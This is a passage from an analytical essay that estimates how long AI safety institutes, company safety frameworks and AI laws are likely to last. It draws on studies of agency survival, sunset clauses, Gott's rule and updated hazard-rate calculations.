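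The American and British AI institutes have almost none of these protections. Both are inside government departments, have no governing board and get their money through a parent body. Trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust serve fixed terms, but these last only one year, compared with the three to seven years that Lewis describes as usual. Their power to choose their own successors protects them better.

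### Protection that changes with age

Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, found that a design feature's effect can change as an organization ages, whereas Lewis assumed in his estimates that it stays constant. They studied 63 federal organizations created in Franklin Roosevelt's first term, which make a good comparison because they all began under the same president and party, during the same economic crisis.

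Only 16 of the 63 organizations still existed in 2007, and more than half had lasted 12 years or less. Of those that ended, 83 percent did so while Democrats, the party that had founded them, held both the presidency and Congress, so hostile successors were not the main cause.

Organizations with a board had a higher risk of ending at first than those without one, but a lower risk after about 6.5 years. Organizations outside any existing agency followed the same pattern, with the change at about 5.5 years. The estimates imply that at age three, having a board multiplied the risk by about four and being outside an existing agency doubled it. By age ten, each feature more than halved the risk.

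One plausible reason is that a parent department gives a young body money, staff and political protection, but later becomes a threat because it can reorganize the body. The evidence is thin, because it comes from 47 endings and the results for distance from the president depended on how the researchers measured it. On one measure, distance was harmful for about four years and protective afterwards. On another, insulation from the executive was protective at first and harmful after about 14 years.

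In this group, independence seemed to increase the risk of closure most at the age the AI institutes are now. If Congress replaced the American centre with a new independent commission, the commission might be safer in the 2040s but would first face several risky years. Congress could instead establish the existing centre in statute and leave it inside NIST, as the House bill would.

### Changing the mission in order to survive

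In *Does organizational adaptation really matter?*, Boin, Kofman and colleagues (2016) tested the common advice to managers that an organization must adapt or die. They studied 142 independent US agencies between 1933 and 2011, 74 of which ended, and used the yearly government directory to record every change in each agency's stated mission. Forty-two agencies never changed their mission, and 13 changed it at least 20 times.

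Changing an agency's mission made no detectable difference to its survival overall, but the timing of the change did. Agencies that changed their mission in the year before Congress passed a law affecting them had 7.4 times the usual hazard of termination, and those that changed it two years before had 4.1 times the usual hazard. Agencies that changed their mission two years after such a law had 0.12 times the usual hazard, though this estimate is very imprecise.

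The researchers conclude that an agency is safest when it waits for politicians to act and then follows. They suggest that an unprompted change attracts attention and makes the agency seem to be failing.

Another explanation is that the same trouble could have caused both the new mission and the closure. A change counted as proactive only if a law followed it, so this group would include agencies whose leaders foresaw a hostile law. Proactive changes were also rare, with about 50 one-year cases in nearly 4,900 agency-years.

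Ministers decided to change the names and missions of the British and American AI institutes, which makes these changes more like the reactive kind, although no law came before them. The study gives little support for dropping "safety" from an institute's mission to please the next government before anyone has asked. It also doesn't show that obedience preserves the mission, because an agency that rewrites its purpose whenever Congress tells it to would count as a survivor even if nothing remained of its original work.

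### Staff and money

Boin and colleagues also found that the quarter of agencies with the smallest budgets closed at about three times the rate of the rest. The link between size and survival is even stronger among international organizations. *Institutional design for a post-liberal order* (Debre and Dijkstra, 2020) covers a sample of 150 such organizations founded since 1815. By 2014, 36 of them had died, and governments had replaced another 16 and merged 9 into other bodies.

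The death rate of organizations with more than 50 staff was 0.1 to 0.23 times that of smaller ones, depending on the period. Wars between members, falling national incomes and the number of competing organizations did not reliably affect the death rate.

Only four of the large organizations ended. Three did so after major upheavals in world politics: the League of Nations, the commission that oversaw the Allied occupation of the Rhineland, and Comecon (the Soviet bloc's economic organization). The fourth, a computing organization called the Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics, closed because its field changed quickly and UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, competed with it. An AI body could easily face the same problem.

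A large staff can help an organization survive by brokering compromises between members, finding new tasks or looking for other money. When the United States stopped funding the UN agency for Palestinian refugees in 2018, the agency campaigned for other governments to give more and kept operating.

But organizations may also have large staffs because powerful governments want them to last. Debre and Dijkstra acknowledge this and don't try to settle which explanation is right. They also measured size in the last year an organization appears in the data, when a dying one might already have shrunk. However, they checked older yearbooks and found that few organizations moved from one size group to the other. They had exact staff numbers for only 100 of the 150 organizations, and most of the missing numbers were for organizations that ended. When they found no sign of a large staff in the records,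 they coded the organization as small, which could make small organizations look more fragile than they were.

Britain's institute has more than 100 technical staff, well above the 50-person mark. The American centre is much smaller and has been losing people. Size probably protects a national institute less than an international organization, because a national institute depends on one government and can't turn to others if it loses its budget. Neither size nor money saved the Future of Humanity Institute, because its university controlled its hiring.

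When a large international organization ends, much of it usually continues elsewhere. *Governance abhors a vacuum* (Dijkstra et al., 2023) examined 26 major organizations that had ended and found that legal arrangements or assets carried over to other bodies in 21 of them. For example, parts of the International Refugee Organization passed to the UN's refugee agency. Building up staff, methods and records may therefore be worthwhile even for an institute that expects to be abolished.

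### Owners who cannot sell

In northern Europe, some founders leave their company to an industrial foundation, a nonprofit whose main purpose is to preserve the business. Bosch and Rolex have owners of this kind. *Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) uses Danish data to compare such companies with others. The foundation-owned companies survived longer, changed owners and managers less often and had less debt.

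Foundation ownership helps a company last because the founder gives up the shares permanently, the foundation's charter requires it to keep the company, and no heirs or outside investors can demand the foundation's profits. Employees may also be more loyal if they trust the owner to be there in twenty years.

Founders choose this structure, though, and they may choose it for companies that are already strong and cautious. A company can also outlast its safety promises. A Danish foundation succeeds if the company survives, but the OpenAI Foundation is supposed to benefit humanity, which might require it to stop the company from doing something profitable. The foundation owns only about a quarter of the shares, so most of the gains go to people who can profit personally. Anthropic's trust has no financial stake. The Danish result is encouraging evidence for patient ownership, but it is weak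 evidence on whether either body would accept a large loss for the sake of safety.

### Texts that people can amend

Most national constitutions don't last long, though they are meant to. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, an early draft by Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2006), counted 736 constitutions since 1789, with a mean life of 14.9 years and a median of 8. Western European constitutions typically lasted 32 years and Latin American ones about 12. The same researchers' later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, reports that half last more than 19 years.

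The gap between median lifespans of 8 and 19 years may arise partly because many constitutions are still in force, so their full lifespans are unknown. If the same share of surviving constitutions ends each year, a half-life of 19 years makes that share 3.6 percent, close to the 3.9 percent for American agencies.

A later version of *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* links three features to a longer life:

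- **Inclusion.** Many groups take part in adopting the constitution, so more of them have a reason to defend it.
- **Ease of amendment.** Opponents can change the part they dislike without replacing the whole text.
- **Detail.** A specific text leaves less room for dispute over what people agreed, and drafters who have negotiated every clause have more to lose by starting again.

The US Constitution has been in force since 1789, even though a small elite drafted it, it is short and often vague, and it is very hard to amend. One exception doesn't refute a pattern across hundreds of cases, but it suggests that a country's circumstances can matter more than its drafting. *An Examination of the Long-Term Determinants of Constitutional Endurance* (Kyriacou and López Velásquez, 2015) extended the research to geography, diversity and historical legacies, which drafters can't choose.

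Flexibility doesn't help every kind of text last. Debre and Dijkstra found that clauses letting members withdraw from a treaty or amend it had no effect on whether an international organization survived. This may be because governments rarely make large changes to these treaties, so the option to amend them often goes unused.

Easy amendment can also hide the end of a constitution or commitment. South Korea has replaced its constitutional system several times by formally amending the previous text. AI companies' safety frameworks have a similar problem, because companies remove individual promises while keeping the document. A company can also normally rewrite its framework alone, whereas amending a constitution usually takes the consent of people outside the government of the day.

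A rule whose details are easy to change but whose main duties are hard to remove would come closer to what seems to work for constitutions. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, the European Commission can change the computing threshold that triggers extra duties for general-purpose models, but it can't remove the duties without new legislation. A company could similarly let its staff update test methods freely but require an outside body's consent to weaken a promise.

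### Expiry dates

A law with a sunset clause ends unless enough legislators vote to renew it. Its opponents can therefore end it by blocking renewal, whereas they would have to win a repeal vote to end an ordinary law.

Suppose an AI law has a 1 percent chance of repeal each year, which gives it a half-life of 69 years. If legislators must also renew it every five years, and do so 90 percent of the time, its average annual risk of ending rises by −ln(0.9)/5, or about 2.1 percentage points, and its half-life falls to about 22 years. With a ten-year renewal interval, the half-life is about 34 years. A short renewal interval can therefore remove most of a law's expected life, even if legislators nearly always renew it.

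The evidence on how sunset clauses affect agencies is mixed. In the study of 142 agencies, those with a sunset clause had 2.5 to 2.8 times the hazard of ending that others had. But this group included any agency with a fixed total budget or a single task to finish, so the result partly reflects agencies that were meant to be temporary. Eleven of the 63 New Deal organizations had a sunset clause, and it made no statistically detectable difference to how long they lasted. Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen speculate that critics might leave an organization alone if they expect it to close anyway, while its staff might work harder to prove its worth.

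American states tried expiry dates on a large scale. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and about three dozen states had one within a few years. Under these laws, an agency closes on a set date unless the legislature reviews and renews it. Many reviews took a lot of time and closed only minor bodies, such as small licensing boards, and several states later suspended or repealed their laws. Texas kept its system and reviews most agencies about every twelve years. It has abolished around 40 and merged or moved about 50 more since the late 1970s. Agencies that survive a review often get new rules or board members, so closures are only part of the reviews' effect.

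### The cybersecurity law that lapsed

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shows how a sunset clause can end a law that most people involved want to keep. The act protects companies from some lawsuits, including antitrust suits, when they share information about cyber threats with the government or each other. It expired at the end of September 2025.

Long-term renewal has support from both parties. A House committee unanimously approved a bill to extend the act to 2035, but Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, has blocked a long extension there. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that he wants the extension to include a ban on government pressure over online speech. Congress has kept the law in force through temporary spending bills, which also exposes it to unrelated budget disputes.

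The cyber threat-sharing law's protections had lapsed twice by November 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). The latest extension runs only until 11 December. DiMolfetta (2026) writes in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to add a long renewal to the yearly defence bill.

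The practical damage seems modest so far. Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that share threat information, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change". He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organizations from sharing, which would be hard to see in a count of existing members. He also said the fight had distracted people from other cybersecurity policy.

The expiry date was supposed to give Congress a reason to update the law, but Congress has spent more than a year considering whether to renew it at all. Daniel wants the law to cover newer threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies an AI model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Daniel proposes renewing the present text for a medium term and using that time to revise it.

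AI legislation may soon run into the same difficulty. The June 2026 draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years and extended the cybersecurity law through fiscal 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). The two dates would have had opposite effects on AI safety rules, because if Congress fails to act, an expiring override returns power to the states, while an expiring safety duty leaves nothing in its place.

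### Whether AI rules should last

Thomas Jefferson thought each generation should be free to write its own constitution, and he mocked people who treated constitutions as too sacred to touch. In 1789 he used mortality tables to set the length of a generation at 19 years, which happens to match the later estimate of the median lifespan of constitutions. Elkins and colleagues accept that a long-lived constitution limits later voters, but think its benefits usually outweigh this because people need time to learn the rules, build institutions around them and recognize when a ruler breaks them. Mexico's 1917 constitution did not match the country's actual politics until the 1940s.

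As a senator in the 1930s, Harry Truman wanted an independent commission to regulate waterways so that transport would not become a "political football". After he became president, he complained that transport policy was scattered among bodies he could not control, and came to favour a single department.

The case for expiry dates is stronger for AI laws than for most others, because the technology changes every few months. An expiry date can also sometimes help a stronger law pass, since people who are unsure about a strict rule may accept it if they know it will end.

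A weak body can do harm just by existing, since a government can point to it when someone proposes a better one. *Explaining the survival of public organizations* (van Witteloostuijn, Boin and colleagues, 2018) offers some indirect support for this worry. It applied a theory from business research to the same 142 American agencies. In the theory, a field with few organizations has room for more, but organizations in a crowded field compete for limited money and attention, and more of them die. The paper found that the number of agencies did affect survival. However, it counted agencies across the whole federal government, so the result doesn't show that one dormant AI institute would crowd out another.

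The case for making AI safety duties permanent is that they protect a large, scattered public against companies that have a strong interest in every renewal vote and can afford to lobby each time. Supporters would have to win every vote to keep the duties in force. If dangerous AI systems are still some years away, a rule that expires in three years could end just before it is most needed.

These arguments apply to different parts of a law. Numbers and definitions go out of date quickly, so it makes sense to give them a review date. Duties to test models, report accidents and protect whistleblowers should age much more slowly. A legislature could order a review of the whole law every few years but leave the old text in force if it can't agree on a new one. That would remove some of the pressure to act, but the cybersecurity law suggests this pressure may have little effect when one senator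 can block a vote.

### Good design or strong support

Bodies with powerful supporters may receive better designs. Suppose half of all new agencies have strong support and 2 percent of them end each year, compared with 6 percent of the rest. Suppose also that founders give fixed terms to 80 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second, and that the terms have no effect. Each year, 2.8 percent of the agencies with fixed terms would end, compared with 5.2 percent of the others. Fixed terms would seem to cut the hazard almost in half, a bigger reduction than Lewis found for them.

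Lewis tried to account for this by controlling for each agency's type of work and the political conditions at its founding. The New Deal study compared organizations with similar origins. Neither could measure how much support each agency had. A convincing test would need bodies to get a feature almost by chance, as in Freitas-Groff's study, where narrow referendum results decided which policies became law. None of the studies of design had a comparable source of chance variation.

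An expiry date is a partial exception. The cybersecurity protections lapsed in 2025 because the law set them to expire then, but that doesn't explain why Congress failed to renew them.

| Feature | Link with survival | AI institutes | Company commitments | AI laws | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed terms and party balance | Longer life, but weak evidence for fixed terms | None in the US or UK | Anthropic's trustees have one-year terms | – | Correlation |
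| Independence from other agencies | Riskier before about age five, safer after | US and UK institutes are inside departments | – | – | Correlation, among bodies with similar origins |
| Waiting for politicians before changing the mission | Safer than changing first | US and UK changes came from ministers | – | – | Correlation; trouble may cause both |
| More than 50 staff | Much longer life for international bodies | UK has it; US centre is small | – | – | Correlation; support may cause both |
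| Foundation ownership | Longer life for companies | – | OpenAI, in part | – | Correlation |
| Easy amendment | Longer life for constitutions; no effect for international bodies | – | Very easy, usually without outside consent | EU can adjust a computing threshold | Correlation |
| Expiry date | Shorter life in one study, no clear effect in another | None known | – | Three-year limit in a draft federal override | Causation for a lapse itself; otherwise correlation |

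## Estimating how long today's arrangements will last

A forecaster can estimate how long a young AI institute, safety framework or law will last in three ways. They can apply the rate at which older bodies have ended, use only the arrangement's age, or start with the rate for older bodies and adjust it as evidence accumulates about how long AI arrangements last. The three methods give very different answers for the same institute.

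### Borrowing a rate from older bodies

At a constant hazard h, the chance of lasting another t years is exp(−ht). For American federal agencies h is 3.9 percent a year, so an agency's chance of lasting another three years is exp(−0.039 × 3), or 89 percent.

| Hazard per year | Where the rate comes from | Lasts 3 years | Lasts 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | US agencies created by statute | 93% | 78% |
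| 3.9% | All US agencies in Lewis's data | 89% | 68% |
| 5.2% | US agencies created by executive action | 86% | 59% |
| 25% | Roughly, single promises in AI companies' safety frameworks | 47% | 8% |

Choosing the row is harder than doing the arithmetic. The American AI centre has no statute, so the 5.2 percent row fits it better than the average does. But it is also smaller than most of Lewis's agencies, and a base rate is less reliable when the new case differs from the old ones.

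### Predicting from age alone

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a rule that needs no comparison group, in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). It assumes that an observer comes across a thing at a random point in its life. There is then a 50 percent chance that this point falls in the middle half. At the start of the middle half, a quarter of the life is over and three quarters remain, so the remaining life is three times the present age. At the end of the middle half, it is a third of the present age. In general,

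P(remaining life ≥ Y × present age) = 1 / (1 + Y)

The American institute is about 3.1 years old. Under Gott's rule, it has a 50 percent chance of lasting between one and nine more years, and its chance of lasting at least three more years is 1/(1 + 3/3.1), or 51 percent. The 95 percent range runs from 1/39 of its present age to 39 times that age, or about a month to 120 years.

The rule has passed some tests. Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, applied it to the 313 national leaders in power on 27 May 1993, and the 95 percent range held for 295 of the 312 whose cases were settled. Of the 44 New York plays running that day, 40 had closed, and the range held for all of them. But the top of the range is about 1,500 times the bottom, so outcomes easily fall inside it, and it could help with few decisions.

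Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, argues that the usual derivations of Gott's rule are wrong. Learning a thing's age rules out shorter lifetimes but doesn't change the relative odds of longer ones, which depend on what the forecaster already knew about such things. If S(t) is the share that lasts at least t years, the chance that something now aged t will reach twice its age is S(2t)/S(t). Gott's rule puts this chance at one half for every age, which is correct only if S(t) is proportional to 1/t, as it would be for something with no typical lifespan.

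Dogs have a typical lifespan. In 1999 Caves listed 24 dogs belonging to people in his department and offered Gott $1,000 bets that each of the six oldest, all over ten, would not live to twice its age. Gott's rule gave each dog an even chance of living that long, and Caves offered two-to-one odds. Gott declined, saying that the rule applies to a dog picked at random and that the oldest dogs are special by definition. By 2008 all six had died, each before reaching twice its 1999 age.

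Caves still thinks Gott's rule is the best available guess when nobody can identify a relevant time scale. Public institutions have several such time scales, including elections, budget years and the ages at which similar bodies have ended. Under Gott's rule, the hazard is one divided by the present age, or about 32 percent a year for a three-year-old institute. It falls to Lewis's 3.9 percent only when the institute is about 26. But Carpenter and Lewis found that the risk for real agencies was low at first and peaked several years later.

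The rule also assumes that we are asking at a random moment, which is doubtful here. Gott says he would not use the rule at a wedding, because the guests are there to see the marriage begin. Many people ask how long AI institutes will last because the institutes are new, or because one has just lost its director.

Gott accepts that data on actual lifetimes can narrow the range. When Bill Clinton had been president for 127 days, that figure alone gave a 95 percent range of 3 to 4,953 more days in office. Data on earlier presidents' terms narrowed the range to between 72 and 4,295 days. Adding the constitution's rules and the odds of re-election narrowed it to between 226 and 2,796, and Clinton served 2,795 more days.

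Anthropic's current safety policy, version 3.4, was 150 days old on 5 December 2026. Gott's rule gives it another 50 to 450 days with 50 percent confidence. Only three of the eight earlier versions lasted more than 150 days, and those three lasted another 17, 136 and 242 days. This is a very small sample, but it suggests a revision before the end of summer 2027.

### Updating a base rate with AI's own record

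A forecaster can also treat the base rate as a starting estimate and let AI's record pull it up or down:

estimated hazard = (a + events) / (b + years observed)

Here a and b work as if the forecaster had already seen a endings in b body-years. The formula follows from the likelihood for a constant hazard h. If initial beliefs about h are proportional to h^(a−1)·exp(−bh), and d endings then occur in T body-years, the updated beliefs are proportional to h^(a+d−1)·exp(−(b+T)h), which has mean (a + d)/(b + T).

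Setting a = 1 and b = 26 gives a starting rate of 1/26, or 3.8 percent a year, close to Lewis's. Suppose the AI institutes have had three events in 20 body-years. The estimate becomes (1 + 3)/(26 + 20), or 8.7 percent a year, and the half-life is 0.69/0.087, or about 8 years. The 95 percent range for the hazard is still wide, roughly 2 to 19 percent a year.

The larger a and b are, the more slowly the forecaster moves away from the base rate. Setting a = 10 and b = 260 keeps the same starting rate but gives it ten times the weight, so the same three events raise the estimate to only 4.6 percent. Lewis's full data would justify far larger values, but only for someone sure that AI institutes behave like ordinary agencies, which is uncertain.

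Gott's rule is a special case. With a = 1 and no events yet, averaging over the uncertain hazard gives a b/(b + t) chance of lasting another t years, which is Gott's formula with b in place of the present age. Applying his rule to a three-year-old institute therefore means assuming that such bodies have so far ended about once every three body-years.

### The same formula on AI's actual record

The table applies a = 1 and b = 26 to the cases so far. Using the same starting rate for every row is crude, but it means any difference between the rows comes from AI's record.

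| Arrangement | What counts as an ending | Events | Years observed | Hazard per year | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutes | Abolition | 0 | 20 | 2.2% | 32 years |
| Institutes | Change of mandate | 2 | 20 | 6.5% | 11 years |
| Institutes | New name | 3 | 20 | 8.7% | 8 years |
| Company safety frameworks | Withdrawal of the whole framework | 0 | 25 | 2.0% | 35 years |
| Company safety frameworks | Loosening or removal of a central restriction | 6 | 25 | 14% | 5 years |
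| Laws and orders | Repeal or revocation | 2 | 15 | 7.3% | 9.5 years |
| Laws and orders | Duties cut or postponed | 3 | 15 | 9.8% | 7 years |

The count of six loosened restrictions is a judgement. It consists of Anthropic's two retreats from its pause promise, OpenAI's competitor clause, Meta's change from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", Google DeepMind's removal of a numerical threshold, and xAI's removal of its limit on lying. The two laws that ended are Biden's executive order and Colorado's 2024 act. Without the executive order, the hazard of repeal falls to 5 percent a year.

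A starting rate of 3.8 percent is probably too low for changes of mandate, because it counts only agencies that lost their identity altogether. A rough alternative is 7 percent a year, based on the study of 142 independent American agencies. Its counts imply at least 347 changes of mission in about 4,900 agency-years, with 20 for each of the 13 agencies that changed most often and one for each of the 87 others that changed. Many of these changes were presumably small edits. Starting from 7 percent (a = 1, b = 14) raises the estimate for AI institutes from 6.5 to 8.8 percent.

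Even the count of zero abolitions depends on how abolition is defined. In July 2026 Britain's new prime minister, Andy Burnham, dissolved the technology department that housed the AI Security Institute and moved the institute to a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Lewis's rule counts an institution as abolished only if its name, functions and location all change together. The institute changed its name and functions in February 2025 and its location 17 months later, so it was not abolished under that rule. But a researcher who compared government directories from January 2025 and December 2026 would find all three different and might count the institute as abolished. That would raise the estimated hazard of abolition from 2.2 to 4.3 percent.

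### Events that come in clusters

The formula assumes that each ending is a separate piece of evidence. Suppose ten AI bodies answer to one government, and each election, held every four years, has an even chance of bringing in a party that rewrites all ten mandates. Four years of observation yield 40 body-years of data but cover only one election, so either no mandates change or all ten do. The formula gives an estimate of 1.5 percent a year if none change and 17 percent if all ten do.

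The American election of 2024 led to the end of Biden's executive order, and to a new mandate and two new names for the country's AI institute. Britain, the United States and South Korea are the only countries with AI institutes where the governing party has changed since the institute was founded. The British and American institutes got new mandates within eight months of the change, while the Korean institute has no known change to its mandate. No institute's mandate is known to have changed without a change of governing party.

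Changes of mandate therefore seem to depend more on elections than on how much time has passed. A constant annual rate probably overstates the risk to the American centre's mandate in 2027 and 2028 and understates it in 2029, when the next president takes office. The next president could also revoke Trump's executive orders on AI.

Changes to company promises are clustered too. Zhu's data contain 230 promises that companies weakened, removed or moved, a rate of 54 percent a year, but these changes came from only twelve revisions. If each revision is counted as one independent event, the 95 percent range for the rate is about 28 to 95 percent, compared with 48 to 62 percent if all 230 changes were independent.

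### Famous cases

A forecaster working from memory will mostly remember arrangements that ended badly. Five well-known promises by AI companies are OpenAI's offer of a fifth of its computing power to one safety team, its ban on military uses and its cap on investors' profits; Anthropic's general promise to pause; and Google's ban on weapons work. Four of these have ended, and the team that was promised the computing power no longer exists. Counting all five as ended, their lifetimes add up to about 16 years, which gives a hazard of 31 percent a year and a half-life of just over two years.

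The calculation is correct but nearly useless, since people know about these promises because they ended. Companies that still keep their 2023 promises rarely make the news. The table above avoids most of this bias by starting from lists of institutes and frameworks, whether or not they lasted. It still omits some that got little attention. For example, France and Australia founded AI institutes in 2025, and adding them would bring the total to about 23 body-years and lower the hazard of abolition slightly, to 2.0 percent.

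### Calendar years and AI progress

All these rates are per calendar year. Elections and budgets follow the calendar, but AI rules also need updating as the technology changes, and it is now changing faster.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on a combined index of benchmarks rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent range 1.5 to 2.8). The figure was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, so the doubling may not apply to the whole industry. Outsiders can't check the estimate properly because Anthropic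 redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

If a legislature writes a technical threshold that would have stayed useful for five years at the old pace, it now stays useful for 3.8 years at 1.3 times that pace, 2.5 years at twice the pace and 1.7 years at three times. One way to combine this with politics is to split the hazard in two:

h = p + k × q

where p is the yearly risk from politics, q is the risk of obsolescence at the old pace of AI progress, and k is the speed-up. With invented values of 5 percent for p and 10 percent for q, the half-life is 4.6 years at the old pace, 2.8 years at twice the pace and 2 years at three times. An institute that can choose its own tests has a small q, but a law with a fixed number in it has a large one.

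A rule can also fall behind AI progress while it is still in force. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research may be an example. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models of July 2026 was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the threshold. In November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. If METR is right, the warning came up to four months late even though the rule's text was intact.

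Fast progress can also make a short-lived rule good enough. If the most dangerous period comes in the next two years, a safeguard that lasts five will still be in force when it is most needed. Forecasters disagree about when that period will come, and they change their minds quickly. In August 2026, though, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reported in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) that its timelines had barely moved. Its most bullish member put a 50 percent chance on a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029, meaning AI that a company would prefer to the world's best human researchers working without AI.

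Less than three months later, largely because of METR's estimate, the group's forecasters all expected this AI in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) lists methods whose central estimates range from February 2027 to mid-2028. Their earlier model had put the chance of so large a speed-up by November at less than 4 percent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt was also surprised, having expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

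Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that experienced forecasters and AI experts had underestimated the pace of progress. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months tended to take six to 18. The forecasters' and experts' underestimates are a reason to take early dates seriously, but 18 months of forecasts from one period of rapid growth are also a single cluster.

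Someone who is unsure when an arrangement will be needed should average its chances of surviving to each possible date, not the dates themselves. For example, a central company restriction with a hazard of 14 percent a year has an 87 percent chance of lasting one year and a 25 percent chance of lasting ten. If it is equally likely to be needed in one year or in ten, its chance of surviving until then is the average of the two, 56 percent. Using the average date of 5.5 years would give 46 percent, which is too pessimistic.

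Short timelines also make a late start more harmful. The EU postponed its duties for standalone high-risk systems by 16 months. At twice the old pace, AI advances as much in that time as it used to in 32 months. The new date, December 2027, falls at the end of the year in which Lifland and colleagues expect AI to overtake human researchers.

### Ranges, and what would move them

The ranges below combine the updated estimates with the borrowed rates and allow for clustering. They are judgements, and the ten-year column is much less reliable because nobody knows what AI or its politics will look like by then.

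| What has to survive | Hazard per year | Until late 2029 | Until late 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A national institute, under any name or mandate | 2–5% | 85–95% | 60–80% |
| A national institute's present mandate | 6–15% | 65–85% | 20–55% |
| A company's safety framework, in some version | 2–6% | 85–95% | 55–80% |
| A central restriction in that framework | 14–25% | 45–65% | 10–25% |
| A single promise in it, at full strength | 25–55% | 20–45% | Under 10% |
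| A law that already applies, with its duties uncut | 3–10% | 75–90% | 35–75% |

Laws that have not yet taken effect are at greater risk. The updated estimate of that risk is 14 percent a year and the raw rate is 45 percent, so the EU's high-risk duties have perhaps a 65 to 85 percent chance of reaching December 2027 without another delay or cut.

Quiet years will change these figures only slowly. If all eight institutes survive 2027, the estimated hazard of abolition falls from 2.2 to 1.9 percent. If one of them closes, it rises to 3.7 percent. A few events would be more informative than another year of survival:

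- The American centre moves formally to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in October that the administration planned to move three of its senior officials there. A full transfer could be the first ending under Lewis's definition.
- Congress puts the centre into law. That would roughly halve its hazard of abolition, if the pattern among older agencies holds, but would do less for its mandate.
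- An institute keeps its mandate after a hostile party takes power. One such case would say more about durability than several years without an election.
- A company's tests find a dangerous capability, and it delays a profitable model because its published framework requires it to. The estimates for central restrictions would then look too gloomy. Another rewrite just before a threshold takes effect would support the high end of the hazard range.
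- Congress overrides the state laws on frontier AI. California, New York and Illinois would lose duties on the same day, and a forecaster should count that as one event, or at most slightly more.
- METR or another outside group repeats the Anthropic measurement at other companies. A speed-up near 1.4 times would leave most written thresholds with a few useful years. A speed-up of three times would make it urgent to revise them, even if no politician ever tried to repeal them.
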